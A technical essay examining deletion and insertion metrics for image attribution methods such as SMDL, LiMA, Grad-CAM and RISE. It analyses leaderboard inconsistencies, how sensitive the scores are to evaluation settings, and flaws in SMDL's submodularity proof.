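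The data probably support the larger gaps between methods, but not the exact order of methods with similar scores. Kernel SHAP and LIME have deletion scores above 0.10, while the best four methods are below 0.07. On insertion, SMDL, Grad-CAM and RISE lead the next method, HSIC, by at least 0.035. RISE is the only older method near the top on both measures.

The choice of comparison also makes SMDL's lead on insertion look bigger. Chen and colleagues call HSIC the state of the art and report that SMDL improves on its bird scores by 5.3% for deletion and 6.1% for insertion. HSIC ranks second on deletion but only fourth on insertion, where SMDL improves on the runner-up, Grad-CAM, by 0.5%.

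The comparison also has no random baseline. If both tests used the same fill, however, insertion minus deletion would average zero over all possible orders, and the methods can be compared with that. The 2025 follow-up by Chen and colleagues defines both scores with zero as the fill and reprints seven of the eight rows unchanged, so the original scores probably used the same definition. For every method except Integrated Gradients, the difference is between 0.57 and 0.66, far better than a typical random order, and most of it comes from the insertion score. It remains unclear how good a deletion score of 0.06 or 0.10 is by itself.

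### SMDL's score depends on the map it starts from

The leaderboard lists SMDL as if it were a separate method like the others, but its row is a combination of SMDL and HSIC. SMDL first needs an existing attribution map to group small patches of the photograph into regions, and then it searches for a good order of those regions. Chen and colleagues tried six different starting maps:

| Starting map | Deletion before | Deletion after SMDL | Insertion before | Insertion after SMDL |
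|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC | 0.0647 | 0.0613 | 0.6843 | 0.7262 |
| RISE | 0.0665 | 0.0630 | 0.7193 | 0.7245 |
| Saliency | 0.0682 | 0.0675 | 0.6585 | 0.6927 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.0810 | 0.0726 | 0.7224 | 0.7231 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.1016 | 0.0951 | 0.6763 | 0.6920 |
| LIME | 0.1070 | 0.0941 | 0.6812 | 0.6994 |

SMDL improved all six maps on both measures, which is better evidence for the method than the narrow lead at the top of the leaderboard. But Grad-CAM's insertion score rose by only 0.0007, while HSIC's rose by 0.0419.

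SMDL's rank also depends heavily on the starting map. The leaderboard shows the combination that scored best on both measures. If it showed SMDL with the LIME map, SMDL would be sixth on deletion and third on insertion. Chen and colleagues also ran SMDL without a starting map, on a plain grid of 10 by 10 patches. This version scored 0.1024 on deletion and 0.6159 on insertion, which would put it seventh on both.

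### The Integrated Gradients row

Integrated Gradients has an insertion score of 0.0422 on the leaderboard, while every other method scores at least 0.6585. The Integrated Gradients row does not appear in the paper's main results, Chen and colleagues' conference slides, or their code page. The leaderboard cites the 2017 paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, but this doesn't show where the score came from, because the leaderboard cites the original paper for every method, including those whose scores clearly come from the 2024 comparison.

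The most likely source is unpublished work by Chen and colleagues. The CelebA leaderboard lists a deletion score of 0.068 for Integrated Gradients, which is also missing from the 2024 paper. Their 2025 follow-up reports the same score, 0.0680, for the same dataset and type of network. The leaderboard also lists their method as "SMDL-Attribution (ICLR version)", after the conference that accepted the 2024 paper, which suggests that whoever entered the rows knew a later version existed or was coming.

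On the bird images, the leaderboard and the follow-up report different scores for Integrated Gradients. The follow-up gives 0.1693 on deletion, more than twice the leaderboard's figure, and 0.5263 on insertion, about twelve times the leaderboard's figure. Chance can't explain differences that large. The other seven rows match to the fourth decimal, so the network and photographs were probably the same, and the difference probably comes from how Chen and colleagues computed or ranked the Integrated Gradients maps.

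The follow-up's own results on ImageNet make it harder to treat the newer figures as a correction. With an ordinary ResNet-101, Integrated Gradients scores 0.0521 on deletion and 0.1482 on insertion. With a ResNet-101 from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions, it scores 0.0482 and 0.0804. Both scores are low in each case, which is typical of maps made of scattered pixels. The leaderboard's bird row has the same pattern, and the revised bird row looks unusual by comparison, but it is still unclear which row is right.

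If both tests used the same fill, reversing a map's pixel order would swap its deletion and insertion scores. The Integrated Gradients map, reversed so that its least important pixels are removed first, would then oddly have the best deletion score in the comparison, 0.0422 against SMDL's 0.0613.

### How far the two rankings agree

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For $n$ methods without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of method $i$, the formula is

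$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The squared differences in the leaderboard table add up to 48, so for all eight methods

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 48}{8 \times 63} = 0.43.$$

SMDL is first in both rankings, which raises the correlation, and it is also the one method that searches for a good order directly. Leaving it out moves every other method up by one place in both rankings. The sum stays at 48, and the correlation among the seven older methods is

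$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 48}{7 \times 48} = 0.14.$$

Knowing how an older method ranks on deletion therefore tells us very little about how it ranks on insertion. But this result depends heavily on the disputed Integrated Gradients row:

| Integrated Gradients scores | With SMDL | Without SMDL |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| 2025 follow-up | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Left out | 0.54 | 0.26 |

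With the follow-up's scores, Integrated Gradients is last in both rankings, and that alone makes them look much more alike. None of the six correlations differs significantly from zero. With eight methods, a correlation must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and with fewer methods the threshold is higher. The comparison is too small to establish whether the two measures generally agree.

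Some disagreement is expected even if both scores work as intended, because the best order for removing regions is not always the best order for restoring them. It becomes a problem when people use either score as a general measure of faithfulness. Someone choosing the more faithful of Saliency and Grad-CAM would pick Saliency based on deletion (0.0682 against 0.0810) but Grad-CAM based on insertion (0.7224 against 0.6585).

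Grad-CAM ranks sixth on deletion and second on insertion, the largest difference among the eight methods. Its smooth map may explain this. Restoring a connected patch of the photograph soon gives the network a recognisable part of the bird, whereas deleting pixels in the order given by a sharper map can remove small important details first. *Making Sense of Dependence* had already found that spread-out maps do better on insertion and sharp ones on deletion, which fits this explanation, but Chen and colleagues did not test it.

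Grad-CAM ranked second on insertion for the birds, but when Chen and colleagues ran the same six older methods on the two face datasets, it had the worst deletion and insertion scores on both. The faces themselves may not be the cause, because the face networks, though also of the ResNet-101 type, used smaller images and a different training loss. Still, a practitioner could not have predicted Grad-CAM's performance on faces from its ranking on birds.

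The 2025 follow-up adds a third measure of faithfulness, μFidelity, which is similar to Sensitivity-n. Integrated Gradients has the second-highest μFidelity of the seven older methods on the birds, 0.2832, but ranks last of them on deletion and insertion. In the follow-up's scores, the μFidelity ranking correlates at 0.36 with the deletion ranking and 0.14 with the insertion ranking. Chen and colleagues caution that μFidelity may not fully capture a map's quality, because a network's output is not necessarily a linear combination of its inputs.

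### Later comparisons

The 2025 follow-up reuses the earlier results as baselines for a new method, LiMA, which searches segments of the photograph and no longer needs a starting map. LiMA scores 0.0560 on deletion and 0.7748 on insertion, so SMDL no longer has the best published result on either metric. LiMA leads SMDL by 0.0486 on insertion, much more than SMDL led Grad-CAM. A second version of LiMA, which uses a different segmentation program, scores 0.0829 and 0.7106, worse than Grad-CAM on both metrics.

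Copying rows from one paper to another is safe only if the network, the photographs and the scoring code stay the same. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) tested RISE and HSIC on an ordinary ResNet-101 with images drawn from ImageNet, much as the 2025 follow-up had done. The results were quite different:

| Method | Deletion, 2025 | Deletion, 2026 | Insertion, 2025 | Insertion, 2026 |
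|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.1101 | 0.2477 | 0.4920 | 0.6218 |
| HSIC | 0.0866 | 0.2271 | 0.4448 | 0.6248 |

The deletion scores more than doubled, and HSIC went from clearly behind RISE on insertion to slightly ahead. A new method with a deletion score of 0.15 would look worse than both methods in the 2025 results but better than both in the 2026 results.

Deletion and insertion agree better in some of the newer results. The 2026 paper also compares seven methods on CLIP's ResNet-101, and the deletion and insertion rankings on correctly classified images have a correlation of 0.86. Without Greedy and PhaseWin, which lead on both measures, the correlation is 0.60. The paper still relies mainly on insertion to compare methods on these images.

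## How the score changes with the evaluation settings

In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, Grad-CAM has a deletion score of 0.0810 and an insertion score of 0.7224 on the bird photographs. Two years earlier, Gomez and colleagues tested the same method on the same dataset and got 0.0286 and 0.16. They used a ResNet-50, which is similar to the ResNet-101 that Chen and colleagues used. Putting the two results in one table would make Grad-CAM appear to have become almost three times worse on deletion and more than four times better on insertion.

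Two more papers report Grad-CAM scores on CUB-200-2011. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) proposes a way to explain misclassified photographs and compares it with older methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) proposes HiT, a network that produces its own attribution maps, and also applies Grad-CAM to it.

| Paper | Network | Fill (deletion, insertion) | Grad-CAM deletion | Grad-CAM insertion | RISE deletion | RISE insertion |
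|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-101 | probably zeros for both | 0.0810 | 0.7224 | 0.0665 | 0.7193 |
| Gomez and colleagues | ResNet-50 | black, blur | 0.0286 | 0.16 | 0.0279 | 0.18 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-50 | blur for both | 0.1861 | 0.3643 | 0.1727 | 0.3549 |
| Jeanneret and colleagues | HiT | zeros for both | 0.10 | 0.33 | – | – |
| Jeanneret and colleagues | HiT | blur for both | 0.21 | 0.49 | – | – |

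Grad-CAM's insertion score varies widely even among papers that nominally use the same network. The 2024 paper on layer-wise relevance propagation reported 0.508 with a ResNet-50, while the other two papers that used a ResNet-50 reported 0.16 and 0.36.

The ranking of the methods also changes between papers. RISE beats Grad-CAM on deletion in all three papers that tested both, though by only 0.0007 in one. On insertion, Grad-CAM is ahead in two papers and RISE in the third.

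### The fill

Jeanneret and colleagues changed the fill while keeping the network and the maps the same. On the bird images, switching from zeros to a blurred copy raised Grad-CAM's deletion score from 0.10 to 0.21 and its insertion score from 0.33 to 0.49, so the same maps look worse on deletion and better on insertion. A paper that deletes to black and inserts from a blur, as the RISE paper did, would report the better figure of each pair, 0.10 and 0.49.

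With a blur, the insertion curve starts higher, but this does not guarantee a higher insertion score, as the results for HiT's own maps on five datasets show:

| Dataset | Deletion, zeros | Deletion, blur | Insertion, zeros | Insertion, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200-2011 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Stanford Dogs | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
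| FGVC-Aircraft | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Blur raised the deletion score on all five datasets, but it raised the insertion score only on the bird images. Therefore, no fixed correction can convert scores from one fill to the other.

The colour that "zero" stands for depends on whether the image has been normalised. Most software normalises an image before passing it to the network, by subtracting an average colour and dividing by a typical spread. A zero before this step is black, but a zero after it is the average colour. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision* gives the usual averages for ImageNet as 0.485 for red, 0.456 for green and 0.406 for blue, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a mid-grey.

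Stassin and colleagues also tried four fills in faithfulness metrics on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images: black, white, random values between 0 and 1, and random values between the lowest and highest in the image or patch. They report that the choice of fill significantly affected the scores.

Gomez and colleagues got an insertion score of only 0.16, even though they started insertion from a blur, which raised the bird scores on HiT. The fill therefore probably does not explain their low score.

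### The size of the removed unit

Gomez and colleagues mask one cell of the attribution map at a time. If the map is a 7-by-7 grid, each cell covers about 2% of the photograph. Zhang and colleagues replace nearly the same area at each step, 1.8% of the pixels, but those pixels need not be adjacent. Masking a whole cell can remove a sparrow's eye and bill together, whereas masking the same number of scattered pixels may leave both recognisable. Large cells also hide differences between maps, because two maps that rank the cells in the same order get the same score, however much they differ inside the cells.

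Chen and colleagues varied how SMDL divides each bird photograph into regions, using HSIC as the starting map. The curve has one step per region.

| Division | Regions | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 by 14 patches | 98 | 0.0769 | 0.6343 |
| 14 by 14 patches | 49 | 0.0652 | 0.6661 |
| 10 by 10 patches | 50 | 0.0689 | 0.6917 |
| 10 by 10 patches | 25 | 0.0613 | 0.7262 |
| 8 by 8 patches | 32 | 0.0686 | 0.7079 |
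| Single pixels | 49 | 0.0859 | 0.5818 |
| Single pixels | 32 | 0.0768 | 0.6398 |

The insertion scores span a range of 0.144, about 38 times SMDL's lead over Grad-CAM in the main comparison. That comparison uses 25 regions, the setting that gives the best result on both scores. With 98 regions, SMDL would have had a lower insertion score than all six older methods in the paper.

The number of regions only partly explains the differences in score. Three of the settings have 49 or 50 regions, but their insertion scores range from 0.5818 for groups of single pixels to 0.6917 for the 10-by-10 grid. When the same way of dividing the image appears twice, the setting with fewer, larger regions did better on both scores.

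However, dividing the image differently changes both the search and the measurement. It gives SMDL different regions to choose from and a different number of choices to make, and it also moves the points at which the curve is measured. We can't tell from these results how much each change contributed. A cleaner test would score one fixed order of pixels with several unit sizes.

The labels for the pixel rows also contain an error. Chen and colleagues list 256 pixels per group for the setting with 49 groups, but a 224-by-224 photograph would have 1,024 pixels per group. Since 256 is correct for the 112-by-112 face photographs, they probably copied the labels from the equivalent table for faces.

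### The number of steps

How much the number of steps matters depends on the formula for the area. Suppose that the class probability is $0.9\,e^{-10x}$ after a fraction $x$ of the photograph is gone. It starts at 0.90 and drops below 0.34 once a tenth of the photograph is removed. The exact area under this curve is 0.090. The table compares the trapezoid formula with a simple average of the probabilities that leaves out the intact photograph:

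| Steps | Trapezoid formula | Intact photograph left out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.097 | 0.052 |
| 25 | 0.091 | 0.073 |
| 100 | 0.090 | 0.086 |

With the trapezoid formula, 25 steps are enough for a curve like this one. Going from 100 steps to 10 with the simple average lowers the deletion score by 0.034, which is more than the 0.0197 gap between SMDL and Grad-CAM on the birds. Using fewer steps with the simple average also raises the insertion score, so it makes a map look better on both measures.

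This matters for SMDL because its improvement with fewer regions is in the same direction. The implementation notes by Chen and colleagues specify one step per region for SMDL, or 25 steps on the bird images. They do not give the area formula, the fill, or the number of steps for the older methods. If the older methods used a different number of steps, part of SMDL's lead could come from how the score is calculated.

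All these protocols keep earlier regions masked when they mask the next one. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, point out that the area under the curve would be useless if each region were restored before the next was masked, because every map would produce the same images in a different order and so get the same area.

### Dividing by the curve's maximum

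Gomez and colleagues divide each probability on a curve by the curve's highest probability before computing the area under it. Because probabilities cannot exceed 1, this division can raise a score but not lower it. Without the division, their insertion score for Grad-CAM would be 0.16 or less, and the gap to 0.7224 would be at least as large.

The division can also reverse the order of two maps, because each curve is divided by its own maximum. Suppose the network gives the correct species a probability of 0.60 on the intact photograph. Map A restores the bird first, which raises the probability to 1.00, and restoring the background then lowers it to 0.60. Its insertion score is 0.70. With map B, the probability never exceeds 0.60, and the score is 0.50. After the division, A still scores 0.70, but B scores 0.83. Chen and colleagues report that SMDL can find a few regions that make the network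 more confident than the whole photograph does, so this kind of normalisation would put SMDL at a disadvantage.

Jeanneret and colleagues normalise differently. They first average the curves of all the photographs, then adjust the average curve by its highest and lowest values. If this means the usual rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, the normalised score is

$$\text{nAUC} = \frac{\text{AUC} - p_{\min}}{p_{\max} - p_{\min}},$$

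where AUC is the area under the average curve, and $p_{\max}$ and $p_{\min}$ are its highest and lowest values. They use this score only to compare maps from different networks, because the networks differ in calibration, meaning how well their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For different maps on one network, they report the ordinary area.

Their normalisation removes differences in the height of a curve. If one network's probabilities are all two-thirds of another's, the two get the same normalised score. But networks also differ in how sharply softmax turns logits into probabilities, which changes the shape of the curve. In an invented two-class network, the correct class leads by 8 logits on the intact photograph and by 5, 3, 1 and −3 as four regions are removed in turn. The deletion score is 0.80. Dividing all logits by 4 leaves every predicted class unchanged but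 lowers the deletion score to 0.65. The normalised scores are 0.79 and 0.60, so normalisation makes the difference larger here.

### The network's tolerance of missing regions

Two networks can be equally accurate on intact photographs but react very differently to masked ones. Gomez and colleagues tested B-CNN and ProtoPNet, two networks with built-in maps that both classify 84.8% of the birds correctly. B-CNN has a deletion score of 0.0208 and ProtoPNet has 0.2964, about 14 times as high. ProtoPNet's maps may be worse, or its predictions may change less when patches of the image are blacked out. The scores can't separate these explanations because both the maps and the networks differ.

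Both of Grad-CAM's scores are much lower in the 2022 paper than in the 2024 one. A difference in tolerance could also explain much of this gap. If the ResNet-50 lost confidence as soon as part of the bird was missing, its probability would fall early during deletion and recover late during insertion, lowering both scores whatever the quality of the maps. Checking this would require running both networks through the same scoring program with the same photographs.

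### The choice of photographs

Chen and colleagues scored correctly classified photographs in their main comparison. On misclassified ones, with the same ResNet-101 and the correct species as the target, HSIC's insertion score drops from 0.6843 to 0.1446. Including even a modest share of misclassified photographs in a test set can therefore lower its average score substantially. The effect also depends on which species is the target, because a network that is confidently wrong gives a high probability to the species it predicted and a low one to the species on the label.

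Zhang and colleagues describe their test set as 500 images from standard fine-grained datasets, but do not say how many the network classified correctly. Their method is meant for misclassified photographs, so that proportion could be unusual. Their insertion scores of 0.32 to 0.43 with a ResNet-50 are hard to interpret without knowing the proportion.

Their paper also reports two deletion scores for what appears to be the same experiment, which runs their method on the birds with a ResNet-50. The score is 0.1027 in the main comparison and 0.0927 in a later table that tests the effect of one component, while the insertion score is 0.4302 in both. Either deletion score beats the closest competitor's 0.1114. However, the score without the component is 0.1014, so the component improves deletion if 0.0927 is right and makes it slightly worse if 0.1027 is right.

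### Whether the rankings survive

Even if scores can't be compared across settings, a benchmark could still be useful if it ranked methods in the same order each time. Duan, Li and colleagues tested this in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* with a benchmark called Meta-Rank. They ran eight attribution methods on 26 combinations of dataset, network and removal order. The datasets include satellite images, food, places and the general photographs of ImageNet, but none is only of birds.

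They removed pixels either from the most important to the least or the other way round, and measured how the network's accuracy fell. With a single fill, the two removal orders correspond to deletion and insertion. They then compared the resulting rankings with Spearman's correlation and called a correlation above 0.8 strong:

| What changed | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| The network | 2 of 18 |
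| The dataset | 5 of 18 |
| The removal order | 0 of 9 |

The two strong correlations between networks were both for ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on the food photographs. On ImageNet, layer-wise relevance propagation had the worst deletion result with Inception-v4 but did much better with ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Guided Backpropagation, another gradient-based method, did very well with VGG-19 on ImageNet but was third-worst with VGG-19 on the food photographs.

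Some of this instability is probably noise. With only eight methods, a few swaps between nearly tied ones can lower a correlation below 0.8, and Duan and colleagues count these swaps like any others. But when they compared versions of one ResNet-18 saved during training, the rankings hardly changed. The ranking after 200 rounds of training had one difference from those after 100 and 150 rounds. A ranking can therefore be quite repeatable for one network and dataset but not hold for others.

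Duan and colleagues respond by combining the 26 rankings into one score per method. For each pair of methods, they calculate the share $P$ of combinations in which the first ranks above the second. They then choose the scores $\kappa$ so that

$$\kappa_1 - \kappa_2 = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

for all pairs. Eight scores cannot generally fit all 28 pairs exactly, so the solution is a compromise. The best method, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, scores 2.32, and Integrated Gradients is second with 2.07. If the fit is good, a difference of 0.25 means that the winner ranks higher in about 56% of combinations, or roughly 15 of the 26. This is little help to someone who has to choose a method for one particular bird classifier.

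### Whether photographs agree with each other

The order of the methods can also change from one photograph to the next within a single experiment. Gomez and Mouchère measure this with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic for agreement between raters that comes from psychological testing. They treat each photograph as a rater that ranks the attribution methods by their scores on it. The statistic is

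$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. If all photographs give the same ranking, $\alpha$ is 1. If they agree no more than chance, it is 0, and it can also be negative.

A low alpha does not necessarily make a benchmark's average ranking unstable. The Spearman-Brown formula, also from psychological testing, estimates the reliability of an average over $n$ raters as

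$$R_n = \frac{n\alpha}{1+(n-1)\alpha}.$$

If $\alpha$ is only 0.05, the estimate is 0.91 for 200 photographs and 0.97 for 600. This is only approximate, because the formula assumes averaged ratings and alpha is calculated from ranks. Repeating the experiment with 600 other photographs would probably give a similar order of methods. But with such a low alpha, the order would be a very poor guide to which method is best for any one photograph, and people usually want to explain one photograph at a time.

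Gomez and Mouchère wanted to find out whether training the network differently makes the photographs agree more. On CUB-200-2011, they scored 12 attribution methods with a ResNet-50 on 200 photographs, one per species. They compared ordinary training with seven alternatives, which combined three changes:

- They added training photographs with masked or blurred regions, similar to the images that the deletion and insertion tests produce.
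- They added photographs with tiny changes designed to mislead the network.
- They replaced the usual loss $-\log p$ with the focal loss $-(1-p)^\gamma \log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. This loss gives less weight to photographs that the network already classifies confidently, which makes it less overconfident.

They report that these changes can significantly improve agreement, depending on the metric, dataset and attribution methods. This suggests that some of the unreliability comes from the network rather than from the attribution methods or the metric. But retraining produces a different network, so a reliable ranking for the retrained ResNet-50 does not show which method best explains the original one. Rankings can also agree across photographs for a bad reason, such as a flaw in the metric that affects all the photographs equally.

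Another approach is to make the metrics more reliable. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) develops new metrics for ImageNet and proposes a way to test their reliability using ideas from psychological testing.

### What a paper has to report

For someone else to reproduce a deletion or insertion score, or to compare a new score with it, a paper needs to give at least the following:

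- the network's weights, its input size and its accuracy
- the list of photographs, whether the network classified them correctly, and whether the curve follows the predicted or the labelled species
- the fill for each test, including the strength of any blur and whether "zero" means black or the average colour
- the removed unit, the share of the image removed at each step, and the method for resizing maps to that unit
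- the formula for the area and any normalisation, including whether it applies to each photograph or to the average curve
- the scores of a random order, and the spread of each method's scores across photographs

The score also depends on the order in which regions are removed. Gomez and Mouchère write that their deletion test starts with the least important regions, although the masks they describe for training cover the most important ones. The first description is probably a mistake, but anyone who followed it literally would find that good maps score higher than bad ones, when they should score lower.

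If a paper also reports the network's average probability on the intact photographs and on the fill alone, readers can estimate the normalised score that Jeanneret and colleagues propose, because these two values are usually close to the highest and lowest points of the average curve. Even with full reporting, scores from two different networks are not comparable. Researchers who introduce a new attribution method therefore have to rerun the older methods on their own network and photographs, with the same scoring program, instead of copying the published scores.

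## Methods that optimise the quantity being scored

SMDL has the best deletion and insertion scores in the 2024 comparison, and it searches for a good order of regions using almost the same measurements as those scores. Whether better scores mean better explanations depends on what the scores are supposed to measure.

### How SMDL orders the regions

SMDL starts from another method's attribution map. For the bird photographs, Chen and colleagues divide each image into a 10 by 10 grid of patches, shrink the map to the same grid and rank the patches by their map values. The four highest-ranked patches form the first region, the next four form the second, and so on, giving 25 regions. The patches in a region have similar ranks but can be far apart in the photograph.

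The search then scores selections of regions. Let $V$ be the set of all 25 regions, $S$ any selection from it, and $x_S$ the photograph with everything outside $S$ set to zero. For an image $x$, $h(x)$ is the list of 2,048 averages that the network passes to its final layer, and $w_c$ is that layer's list of weights for species $c$. The species' logit is $w_c \cdot h(x)$ plus a constant.

The consistency score is the cosine similarity between the visible part's features and the species' weights. It is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated:

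$$s_{\text{cons}}(S) = \frac{h(x_S)\cdot w_c}{\lVert h(x_S)\rVert\,\lVert w_c\rVert}$$

The collaboration score applies the same measure to everything outside the selection, and it is high when the remainder does not resemble the species:

$$s_{\text{colla}}(S) = 1 - \frac{h(x_{V\setminus S})\cdot w_c}{\lVert h(x_{V\setminus S})\rVert\,\lVert w_c\rVert}$$

The effectiveness score favours variety. For each selected region, it takes the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) to the most similar other region in the selection, and adds these distances up:

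$$s_{\text{eff}}(S) = \sum_{i\in S}\;\min_{j\in S,\,j\neq i} \operatorname{dist}\big(h(x_i),h(x_j)\big)$$

The confidence score comes from a second ResNet-101, which Chen and colleagues trained to estimate its own uncertainty. For each of the $K=200$ species, this network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k$, and

$$s_{\text{conf}}(S) = 1 - \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k+1)}.$$

The score is near 0 when the network outputs little evidence for any species and approaches 1 as the evidence grows. Chen and colleagues use it to avoid selections that look unlike the training images. The score also makes the final order depend partly on a network other than the one the map is meant to explain.

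The objective $J(S)$ is the sum of the four scores, each with a weight of 1. The search computes $J$ for every region alone and keeps the best one. It then tries each remaining region together with those already chosen, adds the best, and repeats until every region is ranked. With 25 regions, this takes 325 evaluations of $J$. The search is greedy, meaning that it makes the best choice at each step and never revises an earlier one.

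### Two terms that match the two scores

SMDL's consistency term rewards a visible part that matches the species, as insertion does, and its collaboration term rewards a remainder that does not match, as deletion does. If the insertion and deletion tests also fill hidden regions with zeros, as they probably do, SMDL's search has already evaluated every image that makes up its insertion and deletion curves.

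The terms and the scores still differ because the consistency term uses only the chipping sparrow's weights, while the probability of the chipping sparrow depends on the logits of all 200 species. A region that matches both the chipping sparrow and the clay-colored sparrow can therefore raise the consistency score and lower the probability.

Chen and colleagues tested the terms by leaving some of them out. With HSIC as the starting map, the results on the birds were:

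| Terms in the objective | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.0613 | 0.7262 |
| Without collaboration | 0.0811 | 0.7090 |
| Without consistency | 0.0651 | 0.6753 |
| Without confidence | 0.0632 | 0.7169 |
| Without effectiveness | 0.0623 | 0.7227 |
| Consistency and collaboration only | 0.0641 | 0.7181 |
| Consistency only | 0.1019 | 0.6905 |
| Collaboration only | 0.0771 | 0.5409 |
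| Effectiveness only | 0.0835 | 0.6383 |
| Confidence only | 0.3850 | 0.3455 |

Leaving out collaboration hurts the deletion score most, and leaving out consistency hurts the insertion score most. Leaving out either of the other two changes the scores much less, but leaving out both would put SMDL's insertion score (0.7181) slightly behind those of RISE (0.7193) and Grad-CAM (0.7224).

The confidence term alone does very badly. Its insertion score is lower than its deletion score, so with a shared fill, reversing the order would have given slightly better scores. Evidently, the second network is sometimes confident on images that the first network misclassifies.

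Changing the weights also lets a user trade one score for the other without learning anything new about the network. Raising the collaboration weight from 1 to 20 improves deletion to 0.0597, the best value in any of these tests, but worsens insertion to 0.7174. Raising the consistency weight to 20 improves insertion to 0.7276 but worsens deletion to 0.0645.

The results on CelebA face photographs fit this account less well. An objective with only consistency and collaboration scored 0.1558 on deletion and 0.3617 on insertion, while effectiveness alone scored 0.1211 and 0.5615. The full objective scored 0.1054 and 0.5752. For faces, Chen and colleagues compare the features with those of the intact photograph rather than with a class's weights, and they use 98 small regions instead of 25 larger ones. A single small region on a black background may change the features too little to guide the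 search, but they did not test this explanation.

### The claim of a guarantee

The "SM" in SMDL refers to submodularity, a property of functions that assign a value to each selection from a set. A function is submodular if an addition to a small selection gains at least as much as the same addition to a larger selection that contains the small one. For $S_a \subseteq S_b$ and a region $r$ outside both,

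$$J(S_a\cup\{r\})-J(S_a)\;\ge\;J(S_b\cup\{r\})-J(S_b).$$

A function is monotone if adding an item never lowers its value. A theorem from 1978 guarantees that, if a function is both submodular and monotone and the empty selection has value 0, a greedy search for $k$ items reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the highest value possible with $k$ items. Chen and colleagues claimed in 2024 that $J$ has both properties, and cited this guarantee for their search.

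Their proof relies on the regions being small. It approximates the change in each network's output by a gradient multiplied by the added region, then treats this product as roughly zero. For confidence, consistency and collaboration, adding a region then gives about the same gain for the small selection as for the large one. But the gain could still be slightly smaller for the small selection, which the definition rules out. To show that $J$ is monotone, the proof treats the same kind of product as positive.

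The approximation also fits the bird experiment poorly. Each of the 25 regions covers 4% of the photograph, and their gains together have to take the network from a blank image to a confident prediction, so the gains can't all be close to zero.

The inequality therefore depends on the effectiveness term, which does not always satisfy it, as a small example shows. If regions A and B are at distance 1 from each other, their effectiveness is 2. Adding region C, at distance 0.6 from A and 1 from B, raises it to 0.6 + 1 + 0.6 = 2.2, a gain of 0.2. Now suppose the selection also contains D, a near copy of A, at distance 0.1 from A, 1 from B and 0.6 from C. The effectiveness of A, B and D is 0.1 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.2, and adding C raises it to 1.8, a gain of 0.6. Adding C to the larger selection produces the larger gain, so the term is not submodular. It is not monotone either, because adding D to A and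 B lowers it from 2 to 1.2.

The proof assumes that adding a region shortens the nearest-neighbour distances at least as much in the larger selection as in the smaller one. In the example, adding C shortens A's distance by 0.4 in the smaller selection but not at all in the larger one, where D is already close to A.

In the version of their 2025 follow-up that was online in October 2026, Chen and colleagues no longer assume that the objective is submodular or monotone. They write that regions can duplicate, reinforce or interfere with each other, and they justify the search by its measured results instead of a guarantee. The objective still combines the same four criteria.

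A greedy search can choose poorly when regions reinforce each other. Suppose a network gives a species a probability of 0.20 when shown only the branch, and 0.10 when shown only the head or only the wing. The branch plus either the head or the wing gives 0.25, and the head and wing together give 0.90, with or without the branch. A greedy search takes the branch first and reaches only 0.25 with two regions, 28% of the best possible 0.90. Adding the wing to an empty set gains 0.10, while adding it to the head gains 0.80, so the function is not submodular and the 63% guarantee does not apply.

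### LiMA

LiMA, the method in the follow-up, has two versions. One divides the photograph into 49 regions with SLICO, which groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. The other uses Segment Anything, a neural network that outlines objects and their parts. LiMA computes the confidence term from how evenly the explained network spreads its probability over the classes, so this term no longer needs a second network.

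The weights are now 20 for consistency, 5 for collaboration, 0.05 for confidence and 0.01 for effectiveness. Chen and colleagues explain that the four terms have different numerical scales and that the first two have the most influence. The new weights still bring the objective closer to the two benchmark scores. On 100 ImageNet photographs with the CLIP model, removing consistency lowered insertion from 0.7981 to 0.6250 but improved deletion from 0.1203 to 0.0975. Removing collaboration more than doubled the deletion score, to 0.2529.

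LiMA also builds the order from both ends. Each time it adds the best region to the front, it places one of the eight worst-scoring regions at the back. This search is faster but less thorough. With ImageBind, a model that links images to text and sound, the full greedy search had an insertion score of 0.8099 and took 32 seconds per image, while the two-ended search scored 0.7463 and took 20 seconds. Both used the same objective, so the difference of 0.0636 came from the search alone.

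Comparisons with older methods should account for the computation each method uses. LiMA runs the network 1,660 times per image in its usual setting, while RISE and HSIC run it 500 times each. Chen and colleagues report these counts and describe LiMA as better suited to careful audits than to quick answers. They do not test RISE with as many runs as LiMA, so it is unclear how much that would narrow the gap between the two.

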